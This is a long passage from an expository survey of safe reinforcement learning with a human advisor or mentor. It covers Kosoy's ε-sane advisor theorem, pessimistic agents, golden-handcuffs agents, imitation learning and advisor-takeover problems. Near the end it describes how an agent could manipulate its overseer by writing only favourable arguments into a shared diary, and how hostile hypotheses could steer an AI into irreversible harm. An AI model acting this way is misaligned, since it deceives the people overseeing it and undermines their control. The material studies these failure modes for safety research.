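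The agent can sometimes learn that an action is safe without seeing the advisor take it. For example, a gauge might show whether the agent is in the rich world or the trap world, and so whether c is harmless. Kosoy's agent still would not take c by itself, because the advisor never takes c under any hypothesis. An agent that uses its hypotheses to work out which actions are safe, as in the repair described earlier for slips, would take c once the gauge showed it was harmless. The minimum probability is therefore sufficient for learning but not always necessary. It is necessary when the advisor is the only safe source of information about an action.

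Very large sets of actions cause a different problem, even for an excellent advisor. The definition requires a single optimal action with a probability above ε, and does not add up the probabilities of several equally good ones. If a dial has 1,000 settings, of which 500 are equally good and the rest harmful, an advisor who picks evenly among the good settings never makes a mistake, but picks each one with a probability of only 0.002. With a million settings, half of them good, that probability falls to 0.000002, although the advisor is no worse. The designer could group equivalent settings into one action, but would have to know which ones are equivalent.

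The bound also depends directly on the number of actions, |A|. With a million actions, 1/ε + |A| exceeds a million even if the advisor takes the same optimal action 99 per cent of the time. This dependence looks avoidable. Kosoy covers two kinds of delegation with a single inequality, which needs ε to be below 1/|A|. If the agent delegates because it doubts a planned action, what it learns depends on ε and η but not on |A|. If it delegates because no action passes its test, whatever the advisor does refutes a hypothesis with a probability of at least η, however many actions there are. Treating the two cases separately should therefore remove |A| from the bound. This is an observation about the proof and not a published result, but it suggests that the problem is how rarely the advisor picks any particular good action, rather than the number of actions itself.

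### Keystrokes and whole plans

The definition doesn't specify how much a single action covers. An action may be one keystroke or an entire plan, and the choice can change ε enormously.

In the ten-stage task, an action was one press of a button, and ε could be almost 0.1. If an action is instead a complete sequence of ten presses, and the advisor chooses each press as before, it produces the right sequence with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even without counting other changes, the regret bound becomes about 170 times larger, and the limit on delegations almost 5 million times larger. For long plans, the difference is too large to remedy in practice. A programmer who types the best next character at least half the time has an ε of nearly 0.5 per keystroke, but might produce a particular program of 1,000 characters only once in 10³⁰¹ attempts.

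Using smaller actions has only minor drawbacks. If each plan-sized round becomes 1,000 keystroke-sized rounds, a recoverable setback lasts 1,000 times as many rounds, and t̄ grows accordingly. But the horizon also contains 1,000 times as many rounds, so the two effects roughly cancel in the regret bound. The limit on delegations rises by a factor of about 5.6, the fourth root of 1,000, which is small compared with the gain in ε.

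Small actions also allow the agent to do things the advisor would practically never do. If the advisor would take each of 1,000 steps with probability just over 0.01, the agent may carry out the whole sequence, although the advisor alone would complete it only about once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts. The limit on the advisor's repertoire applies to single steps in particular states, not to whole strategies.

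### Judging a step in someone else's plan

Treating each keystroke as an action seems to remove most of the difficulty with actions no human would try, since any plan on a computer consists of ordinary keystrokes. But the advisor must still have at least the minimum probability of taking a near-optimal action in every state, including states it would never have reached alone, such as being halfway through a plan it would not have started.

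Suppose the agent has written half of a program that works in a way the advisor doesn't understand. The advisor knows every key on the keyboard, but an advisor who takes over at this point may well delete the text and start again. Deleting is safe, but it isn't the best next step. If the advisor would never type the best next character, the condition fails just as it did for c. The agent again can't carry out its unusual idea, this time because of a state in the middle of the plan.

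Typing is easy to undo, so nearly all the danger lies in the command that runs the program. The advisor must have a probability above ε of running a good program and must never run a harmful one. An advisor that can't tell them apart will run both equally often, so it violates the minimum-probability condition if it never runs either and the safety condition if it sometimes does. This problem didn't arise with the hundred-digit lock, because the advisor could recognise the right code even though it couldn't find it. Splitting a plan into small steps therefore helps when a good plan is easier to recognise than to invent.

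Splitting actions into smaller ones can even make the safety condition harder to meet. A builder who cuts through a load-bearing wall, for example, must put in a steel beam at once. If cutting and supporting form a single action, the advisor only has to decide whether to begin. If they are separate actions, then after the cut, every action except placing the beam makes the house collapse. An ε-sane advisor must place the beam in that state with certainty, even if the agent made the cut and the advisor knows nothing about the plan. For work of this kind, larger actions are better, as long as the advisor would sometimes choose them. However the designer divides the actions, the advisor must either come up with long pieces of the plan or be able to continue what the agent has begun.

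Even an advisor that often takes good actions may not be enough if the effects of those actions appear only at the end. Kosoy constructed an example in which the agent prepares by taking actions a and b for as long as it likes, then commits irreversibly. It then receives rewards for as many rounds as it spent preparing, at a rate equal to the fraction of its preparatory actions that were correct. The correct action is a in one possible world and b in the other. The advisor knows when to commit but chooses between a and b with equal probability.

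Each wrong choice loses about one round's reward, and the advisor makes the right choice half the time. But the two worlds look identical until the agent commits, and by then it is too late to change the preparations. In at least one of them, the agent loses at least half the attainable value. This does not contradict Kosoy's theorem, which assumes a finite number of states, because here the state must include a count of past actions that can grow without limit.

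## Guarantees that measure the agent against its helper

If the advisor never takes a near-optimal action, the agent can still aim to do about as well as the advisor. In the example with the rich world and the trap world, an agent that always takes action a, as its advisor does, has zero regret relative to the advisor in both worlds.

This standard applies to an advisor of any skill, but it can be very easy to meet. In the ten-stage task, an agent that never finished would earn no reward, but it would have almost no regret against the advisor, who hardly ever finishes either.

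If the helper starts from the agent's present situation, the comparison leaves out the harm from any trap the agent has already fallen into, just as the episodic measure of regret does.

### Relying on what was safe nearby

In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 survival model, the agent never sees its chance of surviving a round, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's choices.

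To apply those choices to new situations, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of surviving a round in situation x with action y, and let m(x) be the mentor's action in x. Then for some constant L and all situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. If the mentor braked in one situation, then braking in a nearly identical one is almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do there.

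This condition restricts the mentor as well as the world. The mentor may be worse than the best policy, but may switch abruptly between actions only where both would do about equally well. A driver who chooses correctly across a range of almost identical situations, except for one fatal choice in the middle, violates the condition.

The assumption also depends on how one measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description of the images would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent can work without this description, but it must be able to calculate how far the present situation is from earlier ones. That ability amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

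The agent keeps a set of candidate policies for the mentor and gives more weight to those that have predicted the mentor well. In each round it draws one of these policies and looks up its action. If the agent has seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation, it takes the action itself. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights accurate.

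Local generalisation alone is not enough, as a version of the paper's impossibility proof shows. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, a range divided into a million equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the mentor always picks it. The other carries a risk of one in two million in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges. The agent can't learn anything about one section from advice about another. If it asks 10,000 times, it must guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Over 100 million rounds, its chance of survival falls to about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

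This is why the mentor's policy must come from a known, simple class. Plaut and colleagues measure a class's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than some distance" and a million for the million sections. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary may choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that even the braking rules don't meet.

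### From survival to reward

The later paper by Plaut and colleagues covers reward as well as survival, and its definition of regret fully accounts for traps. The mentor and the agent start separately from the same state, and each acts for T rounds. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. Suppose the mentor's first move leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every round, and the agent's leads to one with no reward. The agent's regret is then T − 1, however well it behaves afterwards.

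The agent doesn't use reward observations, so it cannot discover that a suboptimal mentor is wasting time. It can learn to behave like the mentor but cannot deliberately improve on the mentor's policy.

The proof splits the regret into two parts by asking what the mentor would earn in the states that the agent visits.

1. The agent may choose worse actions than the mentor would in those states.
2. The agent may also have reached worse states than the mentor would have. A single wrong turn can lose the reward of every later round.

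Plaut and colleagues control the second, more dangerous part by treating a wrong turn as a catastrophe in the survival model. The agent never sees the survival chances, so a single run satisfies the survival guarantee for every admissible definition of catastrophe, including this one. They show that the regret is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk in the survival model. If that risk adds up to 0.001 over a million rounds, the agent loses at most about 1,000 rounds' worth of reward.

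The theorem covers only Markov decision processes in which local generalisation holds for the probabilities of the next state, and it again requires the mentor's rule to come from a simple enough class. The average loss per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, both bounds reach 1 per cent after 10⁸ rounds if n is 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ rounds if n is 10.

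### Leaving new kinds of events to the mentor

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) starts with a countable list of possible worlds and another of possible mentors. The true world and the true mentor must be on these lists. What happens next in a world may depend on its whole past, and the mentor may act randomly and need not be optimal. The paper does not assume that similar situations are similarly safe.

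The agent takes worlds in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share β of its belief, for example 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those worlds. It defers to the mentor if the worst case is zero for every policy. It may also defer if a world and a mentor drawn at random from its lists suggest that the mentor could earn more.

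In the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero. However, the two policies are compared from whatever situation the agent has reached, so the guarantee can hold even if the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Protection against such mistakes requires a separate theorem.

That theorem concerns any event E that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. Let w be the agent's initial probability for a world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as E has never happened, the agent's experience fits this doomed world as well as the real one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the doomed world in mind and avoids causing E. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

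(1 − β) / w

If w is 0.00001, setting β to 0.9999999 limits this probability to 1 per cent. The designers don't need to know how to describe E. The mentor doesn't need to recognise the danger in someone else's plan either. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to do so even if it would never carry out such a plan itself.

The theorem does not limit E by the mentor's accident rate, and one of the paper's examples shows why it cannot. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices favour heads. E would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone, but it is certain to happen with the agent, however large β is.

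A very pessimistic agent is nevertheless unlikely to be the first to cause E, so the mentor must usually make the decisive toss. In the theorem, whoever takes the last step counts as the cause of an event, even if the agent did nearly all the preparation. This makes no difference when the event is harmless, but when it is a catastrophe, the mentor must be safe in situations that the agent has created, not just in those the mentor would have reached alone.

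A mentor who can slip causes two further difficulties. The agent may still make infinitely many requests even though its probability of asking approaches zero, so a fixed risk per request can add up without limit. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take, but this rules out nothing if the mentor has even a tiny chance of taking every action. One slip in a billion undermined Kosoy's original safety test in the same way.

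### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design and allows several mentors. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes rewards as low as −L are possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action. At random moments, a randomly chosen mentor also takes control for a longer stretch so that the agent can learn from it.

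These stretches require much more of a mentor than single decisions do. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their theorem gives the mentors control for about 230 rounds at a time around the millionth round, and for about 70 per cent of all rounds. Around the trillionth round, each stretch lasts about 460 rounds, but the mentors control only about 4 per cent of all rounds. In return, the agent does at least almost as well as the best of its mentors in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with the comparison again starting from the agent's own situation.

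The safety result is stronger than the one in the 2020 paper because it holds with certainty. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes the event before one of the mentors does. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L. The agent must also defer when expected value is low, and the bound on how often this happens grows in proportion to L. If K + C is 20, L must be at least about a million. At that L, with a discount factor of 0.99 and an initial probability of 0.001 for the true world, the bound is about 720 million rounds.

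A larger L also gives some protection after a mentor's mistake. If L is a million times the minimum for a particular event, the agent's own policy causes none of the first 6,000 or so occurrences. This helps with accidents that people can survive and that can happen again. If the first accident is fatal, safety depends on the mentors never causing it, and each additional mentor is another who might.

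The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it will not achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond any mentor's ability. In the ten-stage task, a large enough L would stop the agent from being the first to complete the tenth stage, even if it had learnt the right button for every stage, whereas Kosoy's agent would complete it.

### Keeping the demonstrator's rare accidents rare

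Only the imitator described earlier has a guarantee based on how likely an event is under the helper's policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give the full bound in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

The imitator compares only the leading models of the demonstrator. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models that are at least as likely, itself included. If the true model has initial probability w, it remains among the leading models throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, so a smaller α makes it less likely to be dropped. But a smaller α also keeps more of the wrong models, and the bound on requests grows like 1/α³.

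The bound on accidents is numerically extremely weak. Suppose there are two actions, w is 0.1, α is 0.001 and the imitator runs for 1,000 rounds. The bound is then below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−800,000). Raising w to 0.9 and α to 0.01 changes this threshold to about e^(−43,000). The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the imitator's risk when the demonstrator causes an accident once in a billion runs. It does prove that the imitator's risk approaches zero as the demonstrator's does, apart from the small chance α/w that the true model drops out.

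A small simulation by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the method performs much better than its bound guarantees. An imitator chooses restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. The demonstrator it imitates varies four features of the restaurants at random, with probabilities that suit each client. A client leaves if the choices provide strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. About 12,300 rounds in each run required a recommendation, so the demonstrator made about 4 per cent of the recommendations. However, the test favoured the imitator, because its list of about half a million models included the true one.

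The accident bound also requires that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. A demonstrator who pays less attention because the imitator usually acts alone would violate this condition.

### Which demands recur

The table compares these results with Kosoy's theorem for an ε-sane advisor.

| Result | May the helper err? | Must it ever be optimal? | Must it always be reachable? | Other assumptions | Guarantee |
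|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, ε-sane advisor | only without losing long-run value | yes, with probability above ε in every state | yes | finitely many states; a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | reward close to the best policy's |
| Plaut and colleagues, survival | yes, but not erratically | no | yes | local generalisation; a known, simple class of mentor policies | chance of survival close to the mentor's |
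| Plaut and colleagues, reward | yes, but not erratically | no | yes | as for survival, with local generalisation for the next state | average reward close to the mentor's from the same start |
| Cohen and Hutter | yes, but its accidents set precedents | no | yes | countable lists that include the true world and mentor | eventually at least the mentor's value; probably never the first to cause a given event |
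| Ebtekar and Cohen | yes, but its accidents set precedents | no | yes, for long stretches | a computable world; a large enough L | nearly always about the best mentor's value; never the first to cause a simple event |
| Cohen and colleagues | yes | no | yes | a countable list that includes the true demonstrator; no reaction to who acted earlier | events that are extremely rare under the demonstrator stay unlikely |

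Only Kosoy's theorem requires optimal actions, because only that theorem guarantees results close to the best possible. The pessimistic agent may also outperform its mentor, as the coin example shows, but its theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Safety matters in every row. An unsafe advisor invalidates Kosoy's guarantee, whereas a guarantee may remain valid with an unsafe mentor but be of little use. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

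All six results require a helper who can step in at any moment. Capable mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain from acting. Abstaining helps only if it is harmless, and even then it doesn't always suffice. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible.

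Each proof also assumes that the truth lies within some class of possibilities. This class describes the helper for Plaut and colleagues and for the imitator, the world for Ebtekar and Cohen, and both for Kosoy and for Cohen and Hutter. The class of all computable worlds is broad enough to make the assumption mild, but no computer can carry out the calculations it requires. Narrower classes are easier to compute with but more likely to leave out the truth. Cohen and colleagues expect any computational model of a real demonstrator to differ somewhat from the person, and their theorems do not cover a model that is only approximately right.

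## What the advisor must know, and what the agent must know about the advisor

ε-sanity is a condition on what the advisor does, and the definition never mentions what the advisor knows. But an action counts as safe only if it loses no long-run value in the true environment, so good judgement on the available evidence isn't enough. A doctor who prescribes the drug that every textbook recommends fails the condition if the drug turns out to be deadlier than another treatment. Apart from luck, an advisor who never enters a trap must in effect know where the traps are.

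### Where the traps are

Rohin Shah (2019), in *AN 57 Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, describes the advisor as someone "who knows the environment". This is a lot to know, because in Shah's account a trap could be a world without humans or the result of any irreversible action that leaves the agent less able to earn reward.

Some traps concern the agent itself. Kosoy's model sharply separates the agent from its environment, but Shah worried that a real agent runs on hardware that its actions can affect. Kosoy replied that anything that breaches this boundary should count as destroying the agent, and so as a trap. The theorem then needs no change, but the advisor must also know which actions would damage or rewrite the machine. A surgeon advising a surgical robot may know the patient well but not know which actions would harm the robot.

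Shah calls the safety condition and the minimum-probability condition unrealistic for a human advisor. Kosoy had made a similar admission in 2017 about her soft-maximiser theorem, which also assumes that the advisor in some sense knows the true environment. She argued that nobody can remove this assumption entirely. As in the first example with two environments, an action may be fatal in one world and necessary for high reward in another. Nothing reveals the difference beforehand, so prior knowledge limits what anyone can guarantee.

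A designer can still reasonably expect the agent to do as well as the designer's knowledge allows, with the advisor's choices conveying that knowledge.

### An advisor who is wrong about the trap

A pump has two settings, A and B, and either one earns a reward of 1 per round while the pump works. A is harmless, but B has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of wrecking the pump for good, after which the reward is always 0. The advisor is wrongly convinced that A is the dangerous setting and always picks B.

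The agent starts with two hypotheses, each with probability one half. Under the first, A is dangerous and the advisor always picks B. Under the second, B is dangerous and the advisor always picks A. The advisor is ε-sane under both. Neither hypothesis is true, because the real advisor picks the dangerous setting.

In the first round the agent delegates and sees the advisor pick B. It discards the second hypothesis, which was right about the pump, and from then on runs setting B without delegating. The pump has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000 rounds. Over a horizon of a million rounds, the agent's regret is about 0.999, while an agent with no advisor that chose a setting by coin toss and kept it would have a regret of about 0.5.

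Experience doesn't correct the error in time. Under the remaining hypothesis, B never fails, so rounds without a failure give the agent no evidence against it. The first failure refutes the hypothesis, but it also destroys the pump.

### Near-optimal by the advisor's own beliefs

In 2017 Kosoy proved a corollary of the soft-maximiser theorem for an advisor who is unsure about the world. Each possible state of mind K of the advisor consists of a reward function, which describes what the advisor wants, and a probability ξ_K(k) for each possible environment k. The advisor no longer has to know which environment is real, but must be a soft-maximiser in an averaged environment. The probability of each observation in this environment is the average of its probabilities in the possible environments, weighted by the advisor's beliefs as updated on everything seen so far.

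The agent's prior, meaning its initial probabilities, covers both the advisor's state of mind and the environment. It must give every K a positive probability and satisfy

P(k | K) = ξ_K(k)

If the agent learned that the advisor considers A dangerous with probability 90 per cent, it would adopt the same probability. Kosoy describes this as a belief that the advisor is calibrated, meaning that things the advisor considers 90 per cent likely turn out true 90 per cent of the time.

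The corollary concerns a Bayes-optimal agent, one that earns as much as possible on average according to its prior. For every K, as the horizon grows,

(the best average value of any policy) − (the agent's average value) → 0

where both averages run over the environments with the weights ξ_K. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the averaged environment equals the average of its values in the separate ones. The averaged environment can therefore take the place of the true one in the soft-maximiser theorem.

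How good the result is at a given horizon depends on the prior probability the agent assigns to the advisor's actual state of mind. Kosoy's argument implies that the loss for one state of mind K is at most the average loss over all K, divided by the prior probability of that K. If the average loss is 0.001 and the prior probability is 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.1.

Suppose the pump has a third setting, C, which is harmless and earns a reward of 0.7 per round, and the advisor is 90 per cent sure that A is the dangerous setting and B the harmless one. Under those beliefs, the expected reward per round from always running the same setting is about 0.9 for B, 0.7 for C and about 0.1 for A, so the agent learns to run B. If B is the dangerous setting, the agent earns almost nothing. The guarantee still holds, because the advisor gave that world a 10 per cent chance and the average reward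 over both worlds, weighted by the advisor's beliefs, is as high as it can be.

If the advisor is only 60 per cent sure, B is worth about 0.6 and C is the best choice, so the agent runs C and the pump survives. An advisor who recognises their own uncertainty can therefore prevent the disaster without knowing which setting causes it.

The agent inherits the advisor's overconfidence in the same way. Suppose people who feel 90 per cent sure about pumps are right only 60 per cent of the time. An agent that adopts their confidence runs B and earns about 0.6 on average, although C would have earned 0.7. The corollary still holds, because the calibration condition restricts only the agent's prior. A designer who knew the advisor's record would do better to violate the condition and have the agent assign 60 per cent instead.

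The advisor must also reason extremely well. In every situation, its most likely action must be the best one by its own beliefs, allowing for everything that later observations might reveal. This is easy with three pump settings, but nobody can do it for a hospital or a power grid. The exponential limits on serious errors also remain, but the advisor's own beliefs now determine how serious an error is.

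The advisor's mistaken beliefs do less harm where the agent can test them. Kosoy's second corollary covers an advisor who considers only environments that a single policy could learn without help. The agent then becomes near-optimal in every environment the advisor gives a positive probability, not just on average. If the wrong pump setting only clogged a filter that the agent could see and clean, the agent could try both settings and learn which was better, even if the advisor had been 90 per cent sure of the wrong one.

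Kosoy later suggested judging the ε-sane advisor by the advisor's beliefs as well. The resulting guarantee would be weaker than near-optimality in the true environment, but building such an agent would be the best possible strategy from the advisor's point of view. She noted that this is difficult in a formalism limited to Markov decision processes.

In the pump example, the advisor's confidence that B is harmless should rise from 90 to 96 per cent after 1,000 rounds on B without a failure. In the averaged environment, the chance of a failure in the next round then falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 25,000. The pump looks the same as before, so no fixed table of probabilities can describe this change. A model with hidden states could, by treating which setting is dangerous as hidden. Kosoy thought such an extension possible, but a proof for finite Markov decision processes doesn't cover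 it.

### The agent's model of the advisor

The 2019 theorem assumes that one hypothesis on the agent's list is exactly right about where actions lead and about the advisor's probability of taking each action in each state. The designer must also know an ε that is valid for every hypothesis, because Kosoy uses it to choose the agent's discard threshold and interval length.

Uncertainty about the advisor therefore multiplies the number of hypotheses. Ten possible environments and ten possible advisors form up to 100 pairs, which makes the regret bound about 38 times larger than with ten pairs, other things being equal. The horizon must be 2 million times longer to offset this increase. If the advisor could have any of three habits in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion possible advisors.

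An advisor's fatigue can mislead the agent even if every hypothesis about the world is sound. In the earlier example with a hopeful and a grim hypothesis, the hopeful one assumed that the advisor picks the profitable action a in 1 per cent of cases. The agent rejected the hopeful hypothesis after 688 delegations without an a. If that model of the advisor is right, the agent wrongly rejects the hypothesis with a probability of about 0.001. But a tired advisor might fall back on routine and pick a in 0.1 per cent of cases. The probability of 688 delegations without an a is then about one half, and the agent forgoes half of the attainable reward whenever that happens.

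A designer who assumed 0.1 per cent from the start would avoid this, but under the grim hypothesis the agent would delegate about 6,900 times before giving up on a.

An advisor who learns on the job does not follow a fixed table either. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* assumes an unchanging advisor only to simplify the notation, and Kosoy writes that the results are easy to generalise to advisors who change. But the agent still needs a correct hypothesis about how the advisor changes. If a new habit might begin at any of 1,000 times, the list of hypotheses becomes 1,000 times longer and the 2019 bound becomes more than 30,000 times larger.

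The same post mentions that an advisor's choices may depend on additional information, provided it is irrelevant. Relevant information that the agent can't see is far more dangerous. Suppose a dispatcher sends lorries over a mountain road only in dry weather, which is 70 per cent of days. On a rainy day, the road carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal landslide. The agent's description of the state leaves out the weather, so it sees only that the advisor often chooses the road. Since a sane advisor never takes an unsafe action, the agent concludes that the road is safe and uses it daily, which gives it about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 days.

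The dispatcher makes no mistake here. The certification threshold for slips wouldn't help either, because the advisor picks the road far too often for the choice to look like a slip.

The advisor may also do something that every surviving hypothesis rules out. All the agent's probabilities then become zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. In the 2019 paper, Kosoy allows the agent to behave arbitrarily at that point, for instance by returning to equal probabilities. This is harmless in her proof because it can happen only after the agent has discarded the true hypothesis, and the bound already includes that risk. If the true hypothesis was never on the list, the bound doesn't limit the risk of reaching this point. In her soft-maximiser proof, the agent also returns to equal probabilities if the surviving hypotheses rule out what it has observed but a discarded one allows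 the whole history. If no hypothesis on the original list allows it, the agent delegates in every later round.

More flexible hypotheses might help. In later work, Kosoy studies models that associate each decision with a set of probability distributions. Such a model could allow the tired advisor any rate between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Her master's thesis analyses regret in such a framework for a type of bandit problem, but bandits have no traps, which are the main difficulty of delegative RL.

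### Where the hypotheses come from

In the discussion of his newsletter, Shah suggested that finding the right set of hypotheses was the main difficulty. Kosoy answered that the set should ultimately resemble the universal prior, which covers all computable worlds and favours simple ones. More precisely, it should be whatever a computationally efficient general intelligence needs. She didn't think safety made the choice substantially harder, because a system powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe needs sophisticated models of people anyway, so modelling the advisor adds little difficulty. She granted that the regret bound becomes weaker, but said the prior wasn't the cause.

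Shah was not persuaded, because he thought there would be many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior, or an implicit one that resembled the universal prior. Kosoy replied that by "prior" she meant roughly whatever probability distribution gives an algorithm its best regret bound, so nobody needs to write it down. She added that any reasonable learner must favour simpler hypotheses.

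She argues convincingly that a capable system could include the truth among its hypotheses. But the theorem also requires the advisor to be sane under every hypothesis on the list, and capability alone doesn't ensure that. The original pump has four possible combinations, since either setting may be dangerous and the advisor may always pick either one. An agent that gives all four the same probability learns nothing when the advisor picks B, because B is still equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. Kosoy's agent learns from the advice because the designer has left out the two combinations in which the advisor is wrong.

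A designer could instead keep those two and give them a combined probability of 10 per cent. When the advisor picks B, the agent then becomes 90 per cent sure that B is harmless, as the calibration condition requires for an advisor who is 90 per cent sure. Either way, the designer must decide how far the agent should trust the advisor about traps. Ordinary experience helps little with this decision, because a mistake about a trap is often discovered only when it causes a disaster.

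*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* also gives some support to Shah's doubt. Its warning about predictive models of a trusted policy matters in practice, because developers keep the leading language models close to a purely predictive model during reinforcement learning.

A very broad set of hypotheses may also contain hostile ones. Shah worried less about an AI causing a catastrophe by mistake than about one causing it deliberately. Kosoy answered that, from a suitable perspective, most deliberate cases also involve ignorance. In one of her examples, a hypothesis describes an agent with its own aims. The hypothesis predicts correctly until a critical moment, then makes false predictions that would lead the AI into an irreversible mistake. Because the hypotheses then disagree about a critical action, the AI delegates to the advisor, whose choice counts as evidence against the hostile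 hypothesis.

This defence works only if the agent hasn't already discarded the true hypothesis. With the discard threshold of 0.0015 from the earlier worked case, a hypothesis that starts at one in a million is discarded after the first round unless the first observation raises its probability more than a thousandfold. Kosoy's theorem avoids the problem by giving all N hypotheses equal probability and keeping the threshold below 1/N, which is impossible for an infinite list of hypotheses. In 2017 she left open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

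### Taking over from the agent

Even an advisor who knows the world well may not know what the agent has been doing in it. In a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a commenter asked why anyone should assume that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes optimal ones. The commenter argued that a person would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world, to judge an action, and asked whether Kosoy had in mind a highly transparent AI or a gradual procedure for building up capable overseers.

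Kosoy restated the problem in terms of memory. An agent's next action depends on its internal state and its observations. Theorists often ignore the internal state and treat the action as a function of past observations and actions. This is acceptable for counting how much information the agent gains, but reconstructing the internal state from that history takes an infeasible amount of computation. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that the advisor acts sanely when working alone, but not when taking over from an AI.

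For example, suppose a patient needs one dose of a drug, and a second dose within the hour is fatal. An AI that imitates the doctor perfectly gives the first dose and then delegates to the doctor. Nothing in the room shows that the patient has had the drug. Working alone, the doctor would remember giving the first dose, but here the AI gave it, so the doctor unknowingly gives the fatal second one. The AI made a sane advisor dangerous even though it did exactly what the doctor would have done.

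Kosoy's solution is a diary in which the advisor records as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary is part of the environment, so both the advisor and the agent can read it. Suppose the doctor always records a dose and never continues a treatment without an up-to-date record. If the agent's hypotheses include these habits, the agent can't certify the next step of the treatment until the record is complete. The agent must therefore keep the diary too, and the doctor finds the first dose there when taking over. Kosoy would also build in the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world.

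The commenter replied that memory was only part of the problem. An advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors won't act sanely in the middle of the AI's plan to build one, and an AI that first explained the reactor in the diary would simply be a transparent AI. Kosoy didn't object to that description. She was interested that nobody would have to add transparency by a separate technique, because the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, and so the AI wouldn't either.

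Shah raised a similar case, in which the advisor fails to realise that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy again relied on the advisor's caution. An advisor who never does anything complicated without understanding it won't build the gadget unless the diary contains a convincing explanation, and the AI may write only explanations that the advisor could have produced. This works only if the advisor declines whenever the explanation is unclear and declining is safe, which it may not be with a half-finished reactor.

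Kosoy conceded that the diary also leaves room for manipulation. The agent could write down every argument for a plan that the advisor might think of and leave out every argument against it. If each note the advisor makes about a plan is equally likely to be for or against it, ten favourable notes in a row would occur only once in 1,024 attempts on average. But each favourable note passes the agent's safety test because the advisor might write it, so the agent can produce the one-sided list whenever its plan requires it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the diary with ideas from debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, but she had not yet formally analysed the diary itself.

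## When the advisor is absent or compromised

Kosoy's theorem assumes that the same trustworthy advisor answers every time the agent delegates. It therefore doesn't cover cases where the advisor is unavailable or has been bribed.

### What "always available" includes

Kosoy builds availability into M[υ], the enlarged environment that contains the advisor. Her definition combines four assumptions.

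- The agent can delegate in every state, including states that nobody has seen before.
- The advisor answers within the round, so the world doesn't move on while the advisor thinks.
- Delegation is free, because the reward depends only on the state of the world and not on who acted.
- The advisor's action has exactly the same effect as it would have had if the agent had taken it.

The last assumption, that an action has the same effect whether the advisor or the agent takes it, is easy to overlook. Suppose a crane operator swings a heavy load slowly, but the agent performs the same action with the motor at full speed. The agent sees the operator swing left, concludes that swinging left is safe, and topples the crane. The designer could list the slow and fast swings as different actions, but then the agent would learn nothing about the fast one from watching the slow one. The opposite problem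 arises when a remote operator correctly chooses to brake but the command arrives a second late, making it fatal to delegate.

### Rare questions at unpredictable moments

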